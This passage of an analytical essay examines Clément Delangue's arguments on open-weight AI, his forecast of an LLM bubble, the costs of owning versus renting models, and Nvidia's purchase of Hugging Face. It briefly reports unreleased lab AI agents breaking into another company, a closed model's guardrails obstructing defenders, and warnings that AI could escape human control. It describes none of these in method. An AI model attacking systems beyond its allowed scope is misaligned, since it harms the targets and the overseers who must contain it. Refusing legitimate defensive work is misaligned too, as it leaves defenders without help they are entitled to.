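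The case shows that a closed model's safety measures can hinder a defender when help is most needed. It is only one case, but the problem is likely to recur because security work regularly involves material that guardrails are meant to block. An open model may not be the only remedy, however. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, used the same incident to argue that American companies should loosen their guardrails. A closed lab could also approve security teams in advance and give them a less restricted version of its model.

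Open weights also let the team run GLM 5.2 locally, so they didn't have to send the stolen credentials and other sensitive data in the logs outside Hugging Face's systems. Neither of those remedies would provide this advantage, which is a strong reason for an organisation to have a capable open model ready before an attack.

On *Face the Nation*, Delangue said the models that attacked his company were unreleased, so preventing releases and keeping AI behind closed doors "doesn't really work". He is right that a review before release would have come too late. But the attack shows that labs need to contain models during testing, and publishing those models would not have contained them. When the host, Margaret Brennan, asked whether the developers had lost control, he compared the system to a dishwasher, which people leave to run by itself and which sometimes leaks. That comparison understates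 the failure, because the system broke into another company.

The incident also fits awkwardly with his long-held view that governments should regulate the uses of AI, not the models. In a post quoted by The Next Web, he compared model weights to steel, APIs to engines and finished applications to cars, and wrote that "we don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars". But the models that caused the harm in July had no customers and were not yet part of any product.

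His proposal for mandatory disclosure deals with this better. He told CBS News that companies should have to report attacks by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. They should also publish the agents' traces, which record what engineers asked for and each step the agent took. Investigators could then tell a human mistake from a fault in the system. The requirement would apply to both open and closed developers, and the case for it doesn't depend on who is right about releasing weights. It wouldn't work on criminals, who have no reason to report themselves.

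### Asymmetry at the Security Council

Delangue made this argument to the UN Security Council by video on 23 September 2026, as the last of four briefers. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also took part, according to Goodtech. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings around the meeting that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control. Delangue instead said that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," as quoted in Stanciuc's *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026).

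He used "asymmetry" to mean that attackers can have better AI than defenders, a few companies better AI than other organisations, and a few countries better AI than the rest. Open models clearly narrow the gaps between companies and between countries, at least for those who can afford the computers to run them. For example, a small country that has GLM 5.2 is better off than one that needs an American company's permission to use its model.

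An open release reaches both attackers and defenders, and Mowshowitz's objection that attackers may use it first still applies. At the 2023 hearing, Jason Matheny suggested aiming instead for research that would give defence an "asymmetric advantage" over offence. Giving everyone the same model does not create that advantage by itself.

The July attack can't show whether equal access makes the world safer. The attacker was a closed lab's experiment, not a criminal with a downloaded model. Defenders used GLM 5.2 to read logs, which didn't require it to be as capable as the attacking models. The case does support giving defenders a model that will help them.

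Criminals can download GLM 5.2 too. Forlini cites a report that it was on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and someone who runs it at home has no account to suspend. Delangue values being able to use a model without anyone's permission, but that is just as useful to criminals. He told Forlini that attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails. This is true of some attackers. Earlier in July, the security company Sysdig had documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. But guardrails can still slow down attackers who don't have an equally good model without them, and each stronger open release leaves fewer attackers without one.

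Delangue also had more at stake than before. He told CNBC that cybersecurity would become a huge market for AI and that open models would probably be "kings" in it. Nvidia's offer for his company was already public when he praised Nvidia's version of GLM at the UN. In *Nvidia’s Hugging Face Deal Highlights the Dangers of Open-Weight Models*, Mallaby and Patterson treated the deal as a dispute over whether unsafe AI or an AI oligopoly is the greater worry. Nvidia had also published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open models, which Delangue cited on *Face the Nation*.

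## The 2025 forecast that an LLM bubble would burst

On 18 November 2025, Delangue told the journalist Dan Primack on stage at Axios' BFD business conference in New York, "I think the LLM bubble might be bursting next year," according to Axios' *Yes, AI is in a bubble. No, it's not just hype* (2025). Investors were already worried about an AI bubble, fearing that they had paid far more for AI companies than those companies would ever earn. Delangue thought the problem was confined to LLMs.

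Delangue made three claims, which *Hugging Face CEO warns the massive LLM bubble could burst next year* (Gülen, 2025) reports more fully. He said that "all the attention, all the focus, all the money" had gone into the idea that one model with enough computing power could solve everybody's problems. He expected companies to use many smaller, specialised models instead. He also thought AI was only getting started in biology, chemistry, images, audio and video. One of these claims could prove true and another false. For example, specialised models could take over routine work without any crash, and LLM companies could lose most of their value while people went on using ChatGPT every day.

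### The bank chatbot

Delangue's example of a specialised model was a chatbot for a bank's customers. "You don't need it to tell you about the meaning of life, right?" he said. A smaller model would be cheaper and faster, and the bank might be able to run it on its own machines.

Delangue had given the same example to Congress in June 2023. Ted Lieu had read in the Washington Post that chatbots lost money every time someone used them, and he cited estimates that OpenAI had lost more than $500 million the year before. He asked Shahin Farshchi, the investor on the panel, whether OpenAI could be profitable, and Farshchi had no answer. Lieu then asked whether any LLM could make money, given the cost of developing and running it. According to the record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Delangue replied that LLMs were a small portion of AI, that companies mostly used smaller,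 more specialised models, and that a bank's chatbot did not need to explain the meaning of life.

Delangue's argument for small models didn't answer Lieu, because a small model can be the better choice for a bank while large models still make money elsewhere. He had also been sceptical about very large models since at least 2022, when he compared them to Formula 1 cars. The 2025 forecast mostly repeated that opinion and added a date, which affects how much weight it deserves.

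### When owning a model is cheaper

The bank saves money by running its own model only if it uses the model enough. Suppose the model costs *F* dollars a month to run, and an API charges *p* dollars per million tokens, the short pieces of text that LLMs read and write. If the bank uses *T* million tokens a month, the API costs *pT* dollars, so running its own model is cheaper when *T* is greater than *F*/*p*.

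If *F* is $1,460, the cost of renting a computer at $2 an hour for a 730-hour month, and *p* is $1 per million tokens, owning is cheaper above 1.46 billion tokens a month. If *p* falls 13-fold, to about $0.08, and *F* stays the same, the bank has to use about 19 billion tokens a month before owning is cheaper. These figures are only illustrative, but the average prices that the investment firm Menlo Ventures published in November 2026 fall between $0.08 and $1. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article about Menlo's findings, gives about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones.

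| Price per million tokens | Monthly use above which owning is cheaper, if *F* = $1,460 |
|---|---|
| $1.00 (illustrative) | 1.46 billion tokens |
| $0.70 (average closed model, 2026) | 2.1 billion tokens |
| $0.13 (average open model, 2026) | 11.2 billion tokens |
| $0.077 (after a 13-fold fall from $1) | 19 billion tokens |

The 13-fold figure is from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), which estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about that much each year. List prices have fallen more slowly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Prices sometimes rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled what it charges for the text its models generate.

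Cheaper AI can favour either renting or running one's own model, depending on whether *p* or *F* falls faster. Falling API prices alone would favour renting, but the same progress produces small models that can do what only large ones could before, and these run on cheaper computers. If *F* also fell 13-fold, to about $112, the threshold would be back at 1.46 billion tokens.

The example leaves out some costs of owning. *F* doesn't include the salaries of the people who keep the model running, and 24% of the developers in Mozilla's survey named maintenance as an obstacle to using open models (27% named computing costs, the most common answer). One computer can also process only so many tokens. Nineteen billion a month averages about 7,200 a second, and a company that needs a second computer pays 2*F*.

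A company can also use an open model without running it itself, because many services host open models and charge by the token. At 13 cents per million tokens, a company saves money by running its own model only if it uses more than 11 billion tokens a month. Low prices are therefore a strong reason to use open models but a much weaker reason for a company to run its own, unless it wants privacy or control.

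### What businesses did in 2026

In July 2026 Delangue applied this reasoning to how companies adopt AI. He said in TechCrunch's *Hugging Face's CEO on why companies are done renting their AI* (2026) that they start with a frontier lab's API while they experiment, then switch to open models as their use grows and the bills become too high. He still expected them to use frontier models for their most valuable tasks.

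Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, fits this description well. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that Harvey's token use rose twentyfold during the year. Its gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June, when it was spending $1.50 on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. In August it released its own model, built by training Kimi K3 further, and its margin turned positive again, though it had also made other changes. Decagon, a customer-service company and the closest example here to Delangue's bank chatbot, now sends 80% of customer queries to its own models. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needed Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, for its hardest tasks, which is roughly the division of labour Delangue described.

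Besides price, the risk of losing access to a model gave companies a reason to leave its provider. OpenAI moved to end its contract with the coding company Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor, and Anthropic had earlier cut off another coding company, Windsurf, while building a rival product. A company that has its own copy of a model can't be cut off in this way.

Other businesses also used open models much more in 2026, although the figures vary depending on whose customers they cover. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open models' share of business tokens on the data platform Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) found that the share among developers who use its service rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, but less than 4% of their spending went to open models. Menlo Ventures' *2026*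 (2026), based partly on a survey of US business leaders, found that open models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but that they received only 4% of spending.

Companies can use open models more than the low share of spending suggests, because open models are cheaper. If open models process 19% of tokens at 13 cents per million and closed models process the other 81% at 70 cents, open models should get about 4% of the money, which is what Menlo found.

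Still, most companies are adding open models while buying far more from the closed labs, so "leaving" is the wrong word. Menlo found that use of closed models grew about 12-fold in the same year, compared with 22.5-fold for open ones, and that the share of business AI spending going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69%. Mozilla's survey challenges Delangue's account more directly. He says companies experiment with closed models and put open ones into production, but the survey found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. He may get a different impression because he mostly hears from companies that come to Hugging Face.

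A switch to open models also doesn't imply a switch to specialised ones. In Menlo's figures, 61% of US businesses' spending on open models went to Moonshot's Kimi, and Kimi K3 is a huge general model. A better measure of specialisation is the share of developers who post-train a model, meaning that they train an existing one further for their own purposes. That share rose from 6% to 10% in a year, and 91% of those developers relied on outside partners. This measure misses companies that use a small model as it is, but it gives little support to the idea that specialised models already do much of the work AI is used for.

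Delangue's bank chatbot may have been an unrepresentative example. He was right that it doesn't need the strongest general model, because a bank's customers ask about a fairly narrow range of things. But the biggest market in 2026 was for coding tools, on which Menlo estimates businesses spend $34 billion a year, out of $77.3 billion for all AI applications. Stronger general models help a lot with coding, because an early mistake by an agent that works alone for hours can ruin everything after it.

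### Valuations and the technology

Part of Delangue's forecast is easy to judge because he gave a date, and with less than four weeks of 2026 left, the bubble has not burst. In December 2025 Axios reported that Anthropic was discussing an investment that could value it at over $300 billion. On 19 November 2026 the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put its value after the first day's trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, more than five times the earlier figure. The shares fell below their offer price within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it.

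There may still be a bubble, since prices also rise before a crash, and such large swings within two weeks suggest that investors have little idea what Anthropic is worth. Revenue is better evidence. Menlo estimates that businesses' annual spending on using AI grew from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, and that every dollar spent on developing models now brings in $1.70 of revenue. That is a much better answer to Lieu's question than anyone gave him in 2023. But the $1.70 isn't profit, because it doesn't subtract the cost of running the models, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

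The claim that too much money depended on too few companies had better support at the time. Axios cited the credit rating agency Moody's, which found that nearly two-thirds of Oracle's future business commitments came from a single $300 billion contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI had trouble paying, Oracle would too, even if customers were happy with ChatGPT.

A crash would not show that LLMs don't work. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, conceded that there "probably is a bubble" but pointed out that Amazon and Google survived the dot-com crash that destroyed Pets.com. Valuations could even fall because LLMs work so well that they become cheap. Two days after Delangue's interview, Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) made a similar argument that cheap Chinese models, as they gained users, added to worries about a bubble in expensive American ones.

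By July 2026 Delangue had narrowed his claim to an "LLM API bubble", according to Podcast Alpha (2026), in *Clem Delangue*, which fits this argument better. This version is about the business of selling access to closed models, so it no longer conflicts with the popularity of open LLMs such as Kimi and DeepSeek. Audible's podcast episode *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* similarly predicts that the closed labs' API businesses will decay even though customers keep paying extra for the best models. It expects this to become clear in five to ten years, but so far the labs' share of spending has gone up.

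### Biology, robotics and video

Delangue's remaining claim is the hardest to test, because almost any progress would fit the idea that a field is only beginning. In July 2026 he was still saying that biology, chemistry, robotics and AI that runs on people's own devices got too little money. The funding gap is large. Chai Discovery, which designs drugs, raised $400 million in one of the bigger recent investments in AI for biology, according to the investment firm Mayfield. Anthropic's share offering raised about 200 times as much.

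The gap alone doesn't show that investors have made a mistake. LLMs already bring in a lot of revenue, while a drug takes years to reach patients and often fails on the way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that some video models are starting to learn how the physical world works, which could help robots, but that robots still struggle in unstructured environments. These findings give some support to Delangue's view that much of the progress lies ahead, but not to any particular view about LLM valuations.

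### Hugging Face's revenue and the sale to Nvidia

Delangue admitted at the Axios event that a burst bubble could hurt Hugging Face. He thought the company would cope because AI is broader than LLMs and because it had spent carefully. It still had half of the $400 million it had raised, which he said counted as "profitability" by the standards of an industry where other companies were spending billions. According to TechCrunch, Hugging Face was close to profitable by ordinary standards in July 2026.

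In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, of which about $11.9 billion will go to shareholders, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of around $150 million a year. That multiple is lower than investors paid in 2022 but still very high, so it may have been a good time to sell for anyone who thinks there is a bubble. Nvidia is also the company that has gained most clearly from the spending Delangue had warned about. The scientist Gary Marcus told Axios in December 2025 that nobody except Nvidia was making "all that much money" from LLMs.

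The sale is harder to reconcile with his case for dispersed control, especially since he turned down a large investment from Nvidia in 2025. If the deal goes through, the leading maker of AI chips will own the main place where people share open models. Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026) reports concerns about competition.

When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the deal, he tried to answer such concerns by promising that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, that it would keep supporting other companies' chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia's computers to use it. Inside the Suits notes that Nvidia's official filing on the deal omits the last promise. Huang resigned in November. Delangue called it a sad day, and Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026)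 reports that he reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI.

His answer is a personal pledge on top of promises from a man who has left. That is weak by his own standard, since he had said he trusts systems and incentives more than people. Nvidia's incentives are only partly reassuring. It sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, so it has good reason to keep open models plentiful, but much less reason to make them run well on chips from AMD or Intel.

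The deal should close in the first half of 2027. Inside the Suits proposes to check a year later whether people can still upload, download and run models built for AMD's or Intel's chips on equal terms.
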